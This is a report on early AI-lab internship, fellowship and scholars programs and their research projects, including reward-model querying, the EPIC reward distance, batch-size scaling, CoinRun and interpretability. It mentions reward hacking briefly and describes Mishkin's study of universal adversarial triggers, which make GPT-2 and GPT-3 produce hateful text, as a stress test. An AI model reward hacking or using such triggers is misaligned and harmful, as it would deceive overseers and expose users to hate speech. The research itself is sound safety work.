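Here *J*(τ) measures how useful the user's answer would be, *p*(τ) is the probability the predictor assigns to the sequence, and λ sets the balance between them. If λ is zero, the invented sequences may make no sense to a person, while a very high λ makes them realistic but means they rarely provide new information for training the reward model.

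Reddy and colleagues used four versions of *J*, each of which produces a different kind of question:

- Sequences on which the neural networks disagree, since the user's answer is likely to change their predictions.
- Sequences that the reward model rates very highly, because some of them will be reward hacking that the user can correct.
- Sequences that it rates very badly, which give it more examples of danger than ordinary experience would.
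- Sequences as different as possible from those the user has already labeled.

They explained the purpose with the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will hit people unless someone diverts it toward others. Suppose that in all the usual cases, one track is empty or the train is already on the track with fewer people. A user who wants to minimize deaths and a user who objects to diverting the train onto anyone would then make the same choices. No amount of feedback on those cases can reveal which kind of user is giving it, but a single question about the rare case where they disagree can.

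In a first test, ReQueST performed at least twice as well as adapted versions of earlier methods in environments with new starting points. In a navigation task, its reward model learned to recognize every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. The earlier methods did not learn to recognize any, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

But the users in these experiments were computer programs that always knew the right answer, and the environments were simple: handwritten digits, a flat map and a racing game. The experiments also began by collecting data from random behavior, which would be unsafe in a real car. Reddy and colleagues did this to keep the experiments simple, and DeepMind (2019) noted in a blog post on the work that the data could come from safe demonstrations by an expert instead.

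### Gleave's distance between reward functions

Gleave's first internship was about how to check a trained reward model. The usual way was to train an agent on the reward model and see how the agent behaved. Gleave and colleagues pointed out that this test can mislead in two ways. The agent may behave badly because its own training failed, even though the reward model is fine, or it may behave well even though the reward model is wrong. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the model has learned that C is better than B. The agent will still choose A, so nobody will notice the error until A is unavailable and the agent chooses C over B.

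They wanted to compare the reward functions themselves. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) gives a number for each step in which an agent in state *s* takes action *a* and ends up in state *s*′. Two functions can give quite different numbers and still favor exactly the same behavior, so simply subtracting one from the other is not much use. *R*₁ and *R*₂ are equivalent in this sense if

*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = λ*R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

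In this formula λ is any positive number, so doubling all the rewards doesn't change which behavior is best. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Φ assigns a value to each state, and the last two terms add reward based on the state the agent enters and subtract reward based on the state it leaves. Over a long run these terms cancel, except for a subtracted amount that depends only on the agent's starting state. The agent cannot change its starting state, so the terms do not affect which behavior is best. Researchers call them potential shaping and often add them to help an agent learn faster.

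Gleave and colleagues' measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC distance, removes these differences in two stages. It first replaces each reward function with a standard version:

*C*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)]

The E stands for an average over randomly chosen states *S* and *S*′ and a randomly chosen action *A*. If shaping raises the reward for arriving in *s*′, it lowers the average reward for leaving *s*′ by a matching amount, and the two changes cancel. The same happens for *s*, and the last term removes any constant added to all the rewards.

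The second stage takes a large sample of steps, works out both standardized rewards for each step and calculates the correlation ρ between them. Correlation ignores scale, which deals with λ. The distance is then

*D*(*R*₁, *R*₂) = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

It is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Calculating it does not require training an agent.

In a small grid world, two of the reward functions that Gleave and colleagues compared, Path and Cliff, lead to the same best route if every move succeeds, so watching a trained agent could suggest that they are the same. If the agent sometimes slips, the best route under Cliff changes, because a small penalty is better than the risk of a large one. EPIC distinguishes the two reward functions even when the sample contains no slips, giving a distance of 0.27.

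Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits the harm from using the wrong reward function. If an agent behaves perfectly according to *R*₂ when the user really wanted *R*₁, the reward it loses is at most

16*K* ‖*R*₁‖ *D*(*R*₁, *R*₂) / (1 − γ)

‖*R*₁‖ is the overall size of the true rewards, and *K* is larger when the sample underrepresents steps that the agents take. The loss therefore approaches zero as the distance does, even in an untested environment. The guarantee is weak for moderate distances. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the grid world, 16 / (1 − γ) is 1,600, so the bound can easily exceed the largest possible loss.

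The experiments are more informative about ordinary cases. In one, an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues used four methods to learn reward functions in one maze. They then trained new agents on each one, some in the same maze and others in a maze with the wall in a different place. They also built a reward function called Mirage, which matched the true one except near a distant false goal, where it gave a higher reward. Returns closer to zero are better.

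| Reward function | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return of agents trained in the original maze | Return of agents trained in the second maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
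| Mirage | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Small distances went with good results in both mazes. The two methods that used demonstrations train an agent alongside the reward function. Those agents did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained on the same reward functions did very badly. Judging the reward functions by the original agents would therefore have been misleading.

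EPIC's ability to detect the flaw in Mirage depended on the behavior sampled. The distances in the table come from a mix of expert and random behavior. With random behavior alone, Mirage was only 0.02 from the true reward, and with expert behavior alone the distance was practically zero, because neither sample included enough behavior near the false goal. Gleave and colleagues acknowledged that no test of this kind can find faults in situations it does not cover. EPIC's users therefore need a good idea in advance of where a reward model might be wrong.

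The method also needs a true reward function for comparison, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggested that people could still compare several learned reward functions and put more trust in those that agreed. That is reasonable but not very reliable, because models trained on similar data can share a mistake.

Other researchers used the measure in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) to test rewards from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. These rewards depended only on the state that the agent reached, so standardizing them only subtracted a constant, and the researchers could calculate the correlation directly.

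### Back to university

None of the three interns seems to have gone straight into a job at DeepMind. Gleave returned to his doctorate at Berkeley. His paper appeared online in June 2020, eight months after the internship ended, and at ICLR in 2021. Leike had moved to OpenAI by the final version of the paper, so when Gleave came back to DeepMind in January 2021, he worked with Geoffrey Irving, this time on reward models for language. In January 2022 he co-founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, and he finished his doctorate the same year.

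Reddy probably also went back to Berkeley. Nearly all of Reddy's 2020 and 2021 papers in the dblp bibliography were written with Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine, the two Berkeley researchers who had also worked on ReQueST. There is less evidence about Krueger. The Mila affiliation on the 2018 paper suggests that Krueger returned to Montreal, and by 2022 Krueger and Gleave were writing papers together, including one on how fragile learned reward functions are.

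Interns normally returned to their degrees afterwards, so their leaving does not mean that DeepMind had decided against hiring any of them. This makes internships hard to compare with the residency, whose members needed somewhere to go when their year ended. An intern might get a job offer years later or from another lab, and by then a doctorate and several more papers would also have helped.

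## The OpenAI Fellows program, 2018–2019

The OpenAI fellowship was partly a six-month trial for a job. OpenAI gave priority to applicants who could join full-time when the program ended, and unlike DeepMind interns, Fellows did not normally have a degree to go back to.

### Two months of study and four of research

In May 2018, while a first class was already at work, Schiavo and colleagues invited applications for up to six places starting in September. Each Fellow would work within one of the lab's research teams and have an OpenAI researcher as a mentor. Fellows would spend the first two months studying a curriculum of key AI topics, learning about OpenAI's projects and writing a research proposal based on their own interests. They would spend the next four months on the project they had proposed. OpenAI paid them about as much as selective Bay Area software companies paid interns.

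Google gave its residents about three weeks of orientation, classes and practice before they started their main projects. OpenAI's Fellows had much more preparation, but only about a third as much time for research.

OpenAI later publicly released part of the Fellows' curriculum as "Spinning Up in Deep RL", a course on reinforcement learning with neural networks, made up of example code, exercises, documentation and tutorials. Josh Achiam, a research scientist who joined OpenAI in 2017, lists the course among his teaching materials on his web page *Stuff I've Done*, as well as a workshop based on it that he led at OpenAI in 2019. An OpenAI biography credits Achiam with both the course and safety research, so at least one person behind the teaching material had done safety research. Rejected applicants could study the same material, though without a mentor or a salary.

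Safety was not among the topics that OpenAI advertised. A Fellow might still have proposed a safety project, since proposals started from the Fellow's own interests, but an applicant had no assurance that a safety researcher would be available as a mentor. (OpenAI now runs a separate Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, which OpenAI (2026) announced in April 2026.)

### The people in the two classes

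The first class finished by December 2018. *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018* (Hall, 2018) described each member as having gone from "machine learning beginner to core OpenAI contributor" in six months. The six fellows were Karl Cobbe, Sam McCandlish, Yilun Du, Josh Meier, Johannes Otterbach and Xingyou (Richard) Song. All of them had written or contributed to papers. OpenAI hired "a number" of them but did not say how many.

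OpenAI hired all six members of the second class and more than half of the twelve Fellows across both classes. That is a high conversion rate for a program aimed at newcomers, but it reflects admissions as well as whatever the Fellows learned. OpenAI had favored applicants who were free to stay, and with only six places it could be very selective.

The members of the second class are harder to identify. One was almost certainly Christine Payne, a classical pianist who later used the name Christine McLeavey. She took part in both the Scholars and Fellows programs, according to Girl Geek X's *Christine McLeavey*. OpenAI listed her among its Scholars in the summer of 2018, so the fall class of Fellows would have been the natural next step. OpenAI also named classical music as one of that class's fields, along with statistics and mathematics.

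Jacob Hilton may have been another member, but this is unconfirmed. *Jacob Hilton*, a profile from MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, describes him as a mathematician with a doctorate in set theory who worked at OpenAI on learning from human feedback, among other subjects. That background fits the class's mix of fields, but the profile does not mention the Fellows program. His membership matters because he now runs a safety nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and one person makes a large difference to a count based on twelve.

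It is also unclear whether there was a third class. OpenAI took applications for one in October and November 2018 and scheduled it for February 4 to August 2, 2019. In May 2019, halfway through those dates, OpenAI did not mention that class and called one starting in July the "next round". The December announcement, by contrast, had said that the following class was already working on its projects. OpenAI does not seem to have published names or projects for a February or July class. Jacqueline Hehir, who managed the company's later residency, said in an information session that OpenAI had been running the Fellows and Scholars programs before it merged them in 2022 (OpenAI, 2025). This suggests that the fellowship continued in some form after 2019, but she gave no dates for its classes.

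### McCandlish and the size of a batch

McCandlish's project was about how to train neural networks quickly. At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, and the training algorithm uses the results to calculate a gradient, which shows how to change the network's parameters to reduce its loss fastest. The algorithm then moves the parameters a short way in that direction.

Larger batches can make training faster, up to a point, because researchers can split them across many chips. In 2018 researchers were using batches of thousands or tens of thousands for image recognition and more than a million for OpenAI's Dota 2 agents. Nobody had a good way to predict the useful limit for a new task, so people mostly tried different sizes.

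McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explained the limit in terms of noise. A batch gives only an estimate of the true gradient, the one that all the data would give. In a small batch the estimate is mostly noise, so more examples help a lot. In a very large batch the noise has almost averaged out, and doubling the batch costs twice as much computing for little gain. The change from one situation to the other comes at about the *gradient noise scale*, which in its simple form is

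*N* = tr(Σ) / |*G*|²

*G* is the true gradient and |*G*|² is its squared length. The numerator, tr(Σ), is the gradient's variance across examples, summed over all parameters. The exact version of *N* also accounts for how sharply the loss curves in different directions, but measuring it requires more computation. McCandlish and colleagues found that the two versions usually differed only by a small constant factor.

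They then worked out how much progress a single step can make. A noisy gradient calls for a shorter step, because a long step in a slightly wrong direction can make the loss worse. If the network takes the best possible step for a batch of *B* examples, the expected improvement is

Δ = Δₘₐₓ / (1 + *N*/*B*)

where Δₘₐₓ is the improvement from a step along the true gradient.

Suppose a tiny network has two parameters and its true gradient is (3, 4), so |*G*|² is 9 + 16 = 25. If the variances of the two components across examples are 1,000 and 1,500, the noise scale is 2,500 / 25 = 100. A batch of 10 then achieves about 9% of the largest possible improvement, a batch of 100 achieves 50%, and a batch of 1,000 achieves 91%. Going from 100 to 1,000 takes ten times as much data but gives less than twice the progress.

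The same reasoning gives a rule for a whole training run. Let *S* be the number of steps that a network needs to reach some level of performance, and *E* the number of examples it processes on the way. *S*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest possible number of steps, which requires enormous batches, and *E*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest possible number of examples, which requires tiny ones. The trade-off is

(*S*/*S*ₘᵢₙ − 1) × (*E*/*E*ₘᵢₙ − 1) = 1

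The ratio *E*ₘᵢₙ/*S*ₘᵢₙ is the *critical batch size*, and the theory predicts that it will be close to the noise scale averaged over the run. If a task needs at least 1,000 steps and at least 100,000 examples, its critical batch size is 100, and the formula gives these results:

| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100,000 |

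At the critical size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. A lab in a hurry might still choose 1,000, which nearly halves the number of steps but requires processing five and a half times as much data.

McCandlish and his co-authors tested the prediction on image recognition, image generation, language, Atari games and Dota. For most tasks they trained networks at many batch sizes, tuned the step size for each, and recorded how many steps and examples each run took. The curves mostly fit the formula well. The noise scale generally predicted the critical batch size to within roughly a factor of ten. That error is small compared with the range of critical batch sizes, which ran from 20 for a small image model to over 10 million for the five-against-five version of Dota.

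The evidence is weaker at the top of that range. Training the five-against-five agents at many batch sizes would have cost too much, so McCandlish and colleagues could only report the batch size the Dota team was using, as a lower bound. The prediction was also noticeably too low for the two image-generating models. The derivation assumes that the loss has a simple curved shape near the network's current position and that researchers have tuned the step size well. McCandlish and colleagues acknowledged that many of its assumptions were unfounded.

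They also found that the noise scale typically grew at least tenfold during training. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) offered an intuitive explanation. A network may first learn to recognize edges and textures, which appear in nearly every picture, so a few pictures are enough. Later it learns about cats and dogs, and can use many more pictures at once before they become redundant.

### A safety researcher's project, but not a safety project

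According to a footnote, McCandlish did this work as an OpenAI Fellow. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's summary names the team that hosted him. It may have been the safety team, since Dario Amodei, a co-author, was one of its two members when Wiblin interviewed him in 2017. The Dota team also contributed, but its part was to measure its own agents. Jared Kaplan, the second named author, was affiliated with both Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI.

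Whichever team it was, the project was not safety work in the sense used here. It aimed to predict how large a batch would be useful, and OpenAI presented the result as removing one possible limit on the growth of AI systems. OpenAI did connect the work to safety, arguing that if training could keep growing predictably, AI might become much more capable within a few years, which made research on safety and responsible use more urgent. It also suggested that policymakers could use such measurements to forecast what future systems would be like. These are reasons for other people to do safety research, and a paper that helps labs train larger models could also shorten the time available for it.

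The project also had a benefit for someone hoping to enter the field, because McCandlish spent his fellowship working with one of the best-known safety researchers at OpenAI. Gilmer had started working on adversarial examples at Google through the people around him, and a Fellow could make similar contacts while working on something else.

### Cobbe's game of unseen levels

Karl Cobbe studied whether game-playing agents learn a skill or just memorize the levels they practice on. Researchers commonly trained and tested an agent on the same levels, which made it hard to tell. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to distinguish learning from memorization.

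CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching any of the fixed or moving obstacles along the way kills the character. The agent receives a reward only for collecting the coin. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers have a practically unlimited supply and can reserve some for testing.

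Cobbe and his co-authors trained some agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, and others on a new random level every time. They used a standard network with three convolutional layers, which detect patterns in images, and a deeper network from earlier research. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents solved.

| Levels in training | Standard network: training levels | Standard network: unseen levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: unseen levels |
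|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

After training on 100 levels, both kinds of agent performed almost perfectly on those levels but failed a third of the time on new ones. The deeper network needed far fewer training levels to close this gap. In a separate maze game, a sizeable gap remained even after training on 20,000 mazes.

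Cobbe and colleagues also tried to reduce memorization without adding levels. They trained agents on 500 levels using methods from image recognition, such as penalizing large parameters, switching off random parts of the network during training, and covering parts of the picture with colored rectangles. Each method helped, but combining several added only a little, which suggests that they were correcting much the same problem. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these methods.

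CoinRun is closely related to a safety problem but does not quite address it. *Concrete Problems* had listed distributional shift as a danger, and John Schulman co-wrote both papers. But CoinRun's test levels come from the same generator as its training levels, so an agent meets only new examples of a familiar kind of situation. The game also cannot show which goal an agent has learned. The coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to look for coins can get the same score as one that has learned to run to the right. Testing whether an agent has learned the intended goal would require moving the coin.

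Other researchers were still using the game as a benchmark almost six years after a Fellow helped create it. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) used it for a harder test, in which agents trained on 500 levels had to adapt to more difficult levels outside that set, including some with enemies they had not met before.

Yilun Du also worked on generalization. One of his two projects was on energy-based models, which assign every possible input a number called its energy, low for inputs that resemble the training data and high for others. These models are hard to train stably at a large scale. In a short account for OpenAI, Du reported that with his methods they produced much better images than comparable models, could fill in missing parts of pictures, and performed unusually well on data unlike their training data. The last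 result is relevant to distributional shift, but Du presented the project as research on generative models, one of the advertised topics.

### Beginners with doctorates

Hall's phrase "machine learning beginner" is true in a narrow sense. OpenAI's first class came from genetics, software engineering, physics and theoretical computer science. McCandlish and Otterbach already had doctorates in physics. They may have been new to machine learning, but they had years of practice at choosing a problem, working out a theory and checking it against data. McCandlish's paper reads like a physicist's work. It starts from a rough approximation, derives a simple law and tests it over a huge range of sizes. An appendix describes the "temperature" of training.

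Payne, too, had more experience than a typical beginner. According to Girl Geek X, she had a bachelor's degree in physics and master's degrees in piano and neuroscience. Before becoming a Fellow, she had finished OpenAI's Scholars program, so she had already completed a machine-learning project under a mentor there.

This helps explain how six months could be enough. Several Fellows already had the research skill Leike was looking for, from work in another field, and only had to learn machine learning. Their success is good evidence that a trained scientist could change fields quickly with a mentor and a salary, but much weaker evidence about people who had never done research.

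Fellows could also earn the standard credential, a first-author conference paper. Cobbe's CoinRun paper, for example, appeared at ICML in 2019. A former Fellow with such a paper could apply to a safety team on much the same terms as someone with a doctorate in machine learning.

OpenAI's next call, for the class due to start in February 2019, was more explicit about research experience. It sought "researchers and scientists" with "previous research project experience". OpenAI still accepted serious self-study as evidence of interest in AI, so a self-taught programmer could apply, but would compete for a few places with people who had spent years in a laboratory.

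## The OpenAI Scholars program, 2018–2021

Christine Payne spent the summer of 2018 in OpenAI's Scholars program before she became a Fellow. OpenAI hoped that some Scholars would join the company, but unlike the Fellows program, the Scholars program was mainly meant "to improve diversity in the field at large". OpenAI argued that advanced AI will not benefit everyone unless a wider range of people build it. None of the four calls for applicants offered a place on a safety team.

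OpenAI also intended the program for people who could not relocate. It noted that residencies and its own fellowship took longer and expected some machine-learning experience, and that people with families often could not move to the Bay Area. Scholars who were already authorized to work in the US could work from home in any US time zone. They could also use a desk at the San Francisco office.

### Four classes and a rising bar

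More than 700 people applied for the eight places in the first class, according to OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) chose eight people from 550 applicants for the second class. The acceptance rate was therefore about 1.1% in 2018 and 1.5% in 2019. OpenAI does not seem to have published application figures for the last two classes.

OpenAI (2019) again planned for eight Scholars in its third call but listed only seven final projects. The fourth class had ten places, and nine people finished, according to OpenAI (2021). It is unclear whether anyone dropped out or OpenAI left places empty. Across the four classes, 32 people completed projects.

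| Class | Applicants | Places | Completed projects | Acceptance rate | Total stipend per Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2018 | Over 700 | 8 | 8 | About 1.1% | $22,500 |
| February–May 2019 | 550 | 8 | 8 | About 1.5% | $22,500 |
| February–June 2020 | Unknown | 8 | 7 | Unknown | $34,000 |
| October 2020–April 2021 | Unknown | 10 | 9 | Unknown | $60,000 |

Each Scholar in the first three classes also received $25,000 in cloud-computing credits, which in the first two was more than the stipend.

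OpenAI raised the entry requirements as the program grew longer and better paid. The third call added two years of software engineering experience to the modest requirements of the first. For the fourth, OpenAI encouraged applications from people with a strong mathematical background who had run an independent project and would complete an online deep-learning course before starting. OpenAI still did not ask for machine-learning experience, but someone who had only just learned to program would no longer have had much chance.

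OpenAI's selection criteria changed too. In 2018 the first criterion on its list was "Impact on you", which asked applicants to explain what the stipend and mentoring would let them do that they otherwise could not. This is almost exactly the right question for a program meant to change people's careers. OpenAI dropped it from the second call and put technical skills first, followed by self-motivation and the ability to build a community (OpenAI, 2018). OpenAI may still have considered the impact on applicants informally, but from 2019 on its published criteria favored people who were more likely to succeed without the program.

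Even so, the early classes were varied. The first included a Navajo painter who also wrote software, a former ballet dancer who had become a journalist, and a startup founder who had worked at Google. Synced's *OpenAI Scholars Initiative Promotes Diversity in AI* (2018) reported that the class had no white men. Backgrounds in the second class included literature, philosophy, cell biology and quantum physics.

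### How Scholars spent their time

Scholars mostly taught themselves, while fellows worked inside a research team. In *Advice on OpenAI Scholars* (2018), Nadja Rhodes, a software engineer in the first class, described the summer as 13 weeks of intensive self-study with some guidance from a mentor. She wrote her own syllabus on language processing and tried to apply a new skill every week or so by reworking tutorials and running small experiments. Nearly everyone in her class planned too much and had to cut back.

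OpenAI guaranteed each Scholar in the first class at least an hour of video calls with a mentor every week, as well as answers to questions by chat or email. Scholars also had a group chat with one another and the mentors. Each Scholar had to publish a weekly blog post about what they were learning, complete a project and release its code. At the end of the program, the Scholars presented their projects at a public demo day.

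Rhodes's final project was a system that wrote commentary about music. She had not set aside any test data because she worried she would have too little for training. By the time she needed a test set, she had used the data too much for a fair test and had no time to collect more. An experienced researcher would probably have warned her in the first week, but a Scholar who had an hour a week with a mentor could easily make this mistake.

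She valued the mentoring and computing credits, but called the program "quite unstructured" and thought OpenAI should do more to prepare Scholars for the job market. OpenAI later did some of this. It promised everyone in the second class an interview for a full-time job, but did not repeat the promise in its third and fourth calls for applications. The fourth class got a set curriculum, help finding work and money to attend a conference.

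Scholars could change their research topics. Mengxin Ji, a fourth-year doctoral student in economics, began the 2019 program with several possible topics, including toxic comments and gender stereotypes in language models, as Ji explained in *OpenAI Scholars 2019* (2019). Ji's final project used reinforcement learning to recognize the sentiment of a text. Payne started by using a soccer simulation to study how agents communicate and ended up working on music.

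Pamela Mishkin joined the third class in 2020 with little or no knowledge of deep learning for language. In *Getting Started @OpenAI*, Mishkin described spending the first two weeks reading, starting with papers suggested by Mishkin's mentor, Alec Radford, on how language models use attention to weigh different words. By 2020, Scholars were posting every two weeks.

The program remained self-directed through its last class. Christina Kim, a member of that class, recalled in OpenAI's *Alternative Paths to Becoming a Research Scientist* (2024) that Scholars did their own research projects and were "a little bit more isolated" than the residents OpenAI took on later, who joined a team. She said it helped to have eight other people with the same problems to talk to.

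### Mentors

A few mentors connected the program to safety research. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who later worked with Adam Gleave at DeepMind, mentored Dolapo Martins. This gave Martins a contact in safety research, but her summer project was not about safety. She wanted to build machines that learn language as children do, and models that could help decipher ancient scrolls.

By 2020 former Fellows had started to mentor newcomers. Payne mentored Alethea Power, Karl Cobbe mentored Jorge Orbay, and Johannes Otterbach mentored Kata Slama. The three were among seven mentors that year and had been new to OpenAI themselves only two years earlier. They had also changed fields, though none of them through safety work.

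### Reading what a game-playing agent has learned

None of the first class's projects seems to have been about safety. In the second class, Janet Brown's project came closest. According to OpenAI's list of projects (2019), she applied activation atlases, which are maps of what a neural network detects, to networks that generate images.

Orbay's 2020 project, "Quantifying Interpretability of Models Trained on Coinrun", examined how well people can understand what is happening inside an agent that plays CoinRun, the platform game Cobbe had helped to create as a Fellow. Researchers at OpenAI were working on the same problem, and *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explains in detail how to measure interpretability in this game. Its acknowledgements list Orbay among many people who contributed anything from discussions to follow-up work, so Orbay's share of the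 results, if any, is unclear.

Their network took in one frame of the game at a time, then chose an action and estimated the agent's chance of reaching the coin. Hilton and colleagues calculated how much each signal in one of the network's layers raised or lowered that estimate, and grouped signals that tended to act together. Several groups corresponded to recognizable objects. Coins usually raised the estimate, while enemies lowered it.

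To test whether one group detected buzzsaws, as they believed, they altered the network to ignore it. The agent then failed because of buzzsaws in 12.8% of levels, up from 0.4%, and its other failures hardly changed. This is good evidence that the group detected buzzsaws. Making the buzzsaws invisible caused far more failures, so the network also had other ways of detecting them.

Hilton and colleagues suspected that such features appear only when training is varied enough. An agent that memorizes a few levels, as in Cobbe's experiments, does not need to recognize a buzzsaw. To test this, they varied the number of training levels and trained two networks at each setting. Two researchers then judged whether eight features in each network made sense, without seeing how many levels it had trained on. A feature had to respond consistently to the same objects and affect the estimate in a reasonable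 way. The table gives averages.

| Levels in training | Unseen levels completed | Features that made sense |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Networks that coped well with new levels were also easier to understand. If this held more widely, it would help safety, because the systems that work best outside training would also be the easiest to inspect. But the scoring was subjective. The two researchers gave one of the networks trained on 100 levels scores of 53% and 9%. They could also sometimes guess from the graphs how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues called their hypothesis "highly unproven".

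The coin's fixed place at the end of every level causes trouble here too, because a long wall always appears there with it. When two objects always appear together, the numbers for each one are not very meaningful. Hilton and colleagues gave the example of a network that should raise its estimate by 2% when the end comes into view. It could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result.

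### Mishkin's triggers

Mishkin's project had a more explicit connection to safety. Mishkin had come to OpenAI to learn how people define and build safe language models, and ended up studying universal triggers, short strings of text that make a model produce hateful language whatever text comes before them. Mishkin started from other researchers' 2019 method that uses information from inside the model to search for triggers automatically.

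The triggers from that method are usually nonsense, so a reader would spot them at once. Mishkin tried to make them less conspicuous by limiting the search to words that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would itself predict. In *Universal adversarial triggers* (2020), Mishkin reported these results:

- The original attacks worked again on four kinds of task, including answering questions and judging the sentiment of a text.
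- Triggers found with GPT-2 also worked on its much larger successor, GPT-3, though slightly less well.
- Triggers meant to produce racist and sexist text also produced text that was hostile to gay and disabled people.
- Triggers existed for vaccines and Brexit too, but their effects were milder.

GPT-3's vulnerability is the most worrying of these results, because an attacker with access only to a small public model might still be able to attack a larger private one. Mishkin gave no figures for it, so the attack's reliability is unclear. The spread of hostility from one group to others suggests that the triggers did not depend on a narrow set of phrases.

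Mishkin was unsure who would use a trigger, since there are easier ways to produce and spread hate speech. Gilmer and colleagues had raised a similar doubt about altered stop signs. Mishkin therefore treated triggers as a stress test. Adding a few words to the end of a Shakespeare play should not make a model produce hate speech. If it does, the model has a fault that its developers should understand, whether or not anyone exploits it. The project's stated aim makes it safety work, and it is probably the clearest case in the first three classes.

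Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argued that researchers had made slow progress even on small changes to images, and that the shift to large language models had made the problem harder. Even deciding whether an attack on a language model has succeeded can be difficult, because whether a paragraph is hateful, for example, is partly a matter of judgment, while an image classifier's answer is either right or wrong.

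### Safety topics in the last class

By 2021, safety was a recognized subject in the program. OpenAI listed "AI safety" and "summarization from human feedback" among that class's topics but did not say who had worked on each. Three of the nine projects are plausible matches for these topics.

Tyna Eloundou worked on imitation learning, a common way to train an agent by having it copy recorded behavior. The recordings may come from several experts with different goals. For example, if half of a set of driving records comes from cautious drivers and half from fast ones, an agent that copies all of them may drive in a way that neither group would, and nobody can tell it which group to follow.

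Eloundou first trained several artificial experts under different constraints and copied one to see how well imitation worked. She then built a system that separates the behaviors in mixed data, so that a user can steer the model toward one of them. She called the result "somewhat primitive". In her summary, she describes the project as a way to steer a model and does not mention preventing harm, though choosing the cautious behavior would be useful for safety.

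Jonathan Ward's talk at the 2021 demo day was titled "Large Scale Reward Modeling", according to Plushcap, a site that lists OpenAI's videos. It is the only one of the nine titles that fits summarization from human feedback, so this was very likely Ward's subject. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* presented this kind of research as part of the company's safety work. A model trained only to predict human writing may make up facts when it is unsure, whereas people want accurate summaries. If Ward worked on summarization from human feedback, the project was close to what OpenAI's safety researchers were doing.

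Danielle Ensign had the most explicit safety motive of the three. In *Biweekly update* (2020), a post from the program, Ensign gave safety as the main reason for the research and described two worries. The first was that powerful systems would get very good at meeting measurable goals that had less and less to do with human happiness, so that a society could look fine by every measurement while its people were miserable. The second was that researchers did not understand what their models were doing.

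Ensign also used the program to learn about the field. The post discusses Paul Christiano's view that researchers should look for practical methods because proving anything about neural networks is so hard. It distinguishes outer alignment, giving a system a reward that matches its designer's intentions, from inner alignment, making sure the system pursues only that reward. It also covers people who put more trust in interpretability or mathematical proof. Ensign went back and forth between these views, and warned readers that the post gave a non-expert's impressions.

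At that point the plan was to design artificial tasks that capture the essential parts of human behavior, and then to prove things about models trained on them. This was very ambitious for six months, and Ensign was spending most of the time reading. *Feedback loops in opinion formation* (2021) describes how the plan had changed by January to modeling how opinions spread and how recommendation systems affect them. Ensign thought much of the analysis might be useless unless checked against data from real people. The final talk was called "Feedback Loops in Opinion Modeling". The November post had already mentioned societies getting stuck in feedback loops that seem good locally but are bad overall, so Ensign probably still had the original worry in mind after the plan changed.

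Only six of the 32 projects were on safety or close to it, even on a generous count that includes Brown and Eloundou. Five of the six came from the last two classes, though OpenAI had not changed the program's stated purpose. By then language models had improved a great deal and OpenAI was doing more research on human feedback, so Scholars who picked their own topics had more safety work around them to choose from.

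### Who got jobs

In September 2018, OpenAI said that all eight of its first Scholars were going on to work or teach in machine learning. It later confirmed hiring Scholars from earlier classes but gave no numbers. Former Scholars' own accounts and job titles show at least four hires, or one in eight of those who finished. The true share is probably higher, because this count leaves out anyone who joined without saying so publicly.

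Payne was the first of the four. By her account in Girl Geek X's *OpenAI Lightning Talks (Video + Transcript)* (2022), she had studied on her own for about a year before applying for anything. As a Scholar, she applied what she was learning to music, which she already knew well. She converted digital scores into sequences of symbols for notes, timing and volume, and trained a network to predict the next symbol. Given the first six notes of a Chopin nocturne, the network could continue them in another composer's style. She developed this into MuseNet, OpenAI's music generator, during her time as a Scholar and Fellow. She then joined OpenAI full-time to work on generating recorded sound, including singing.

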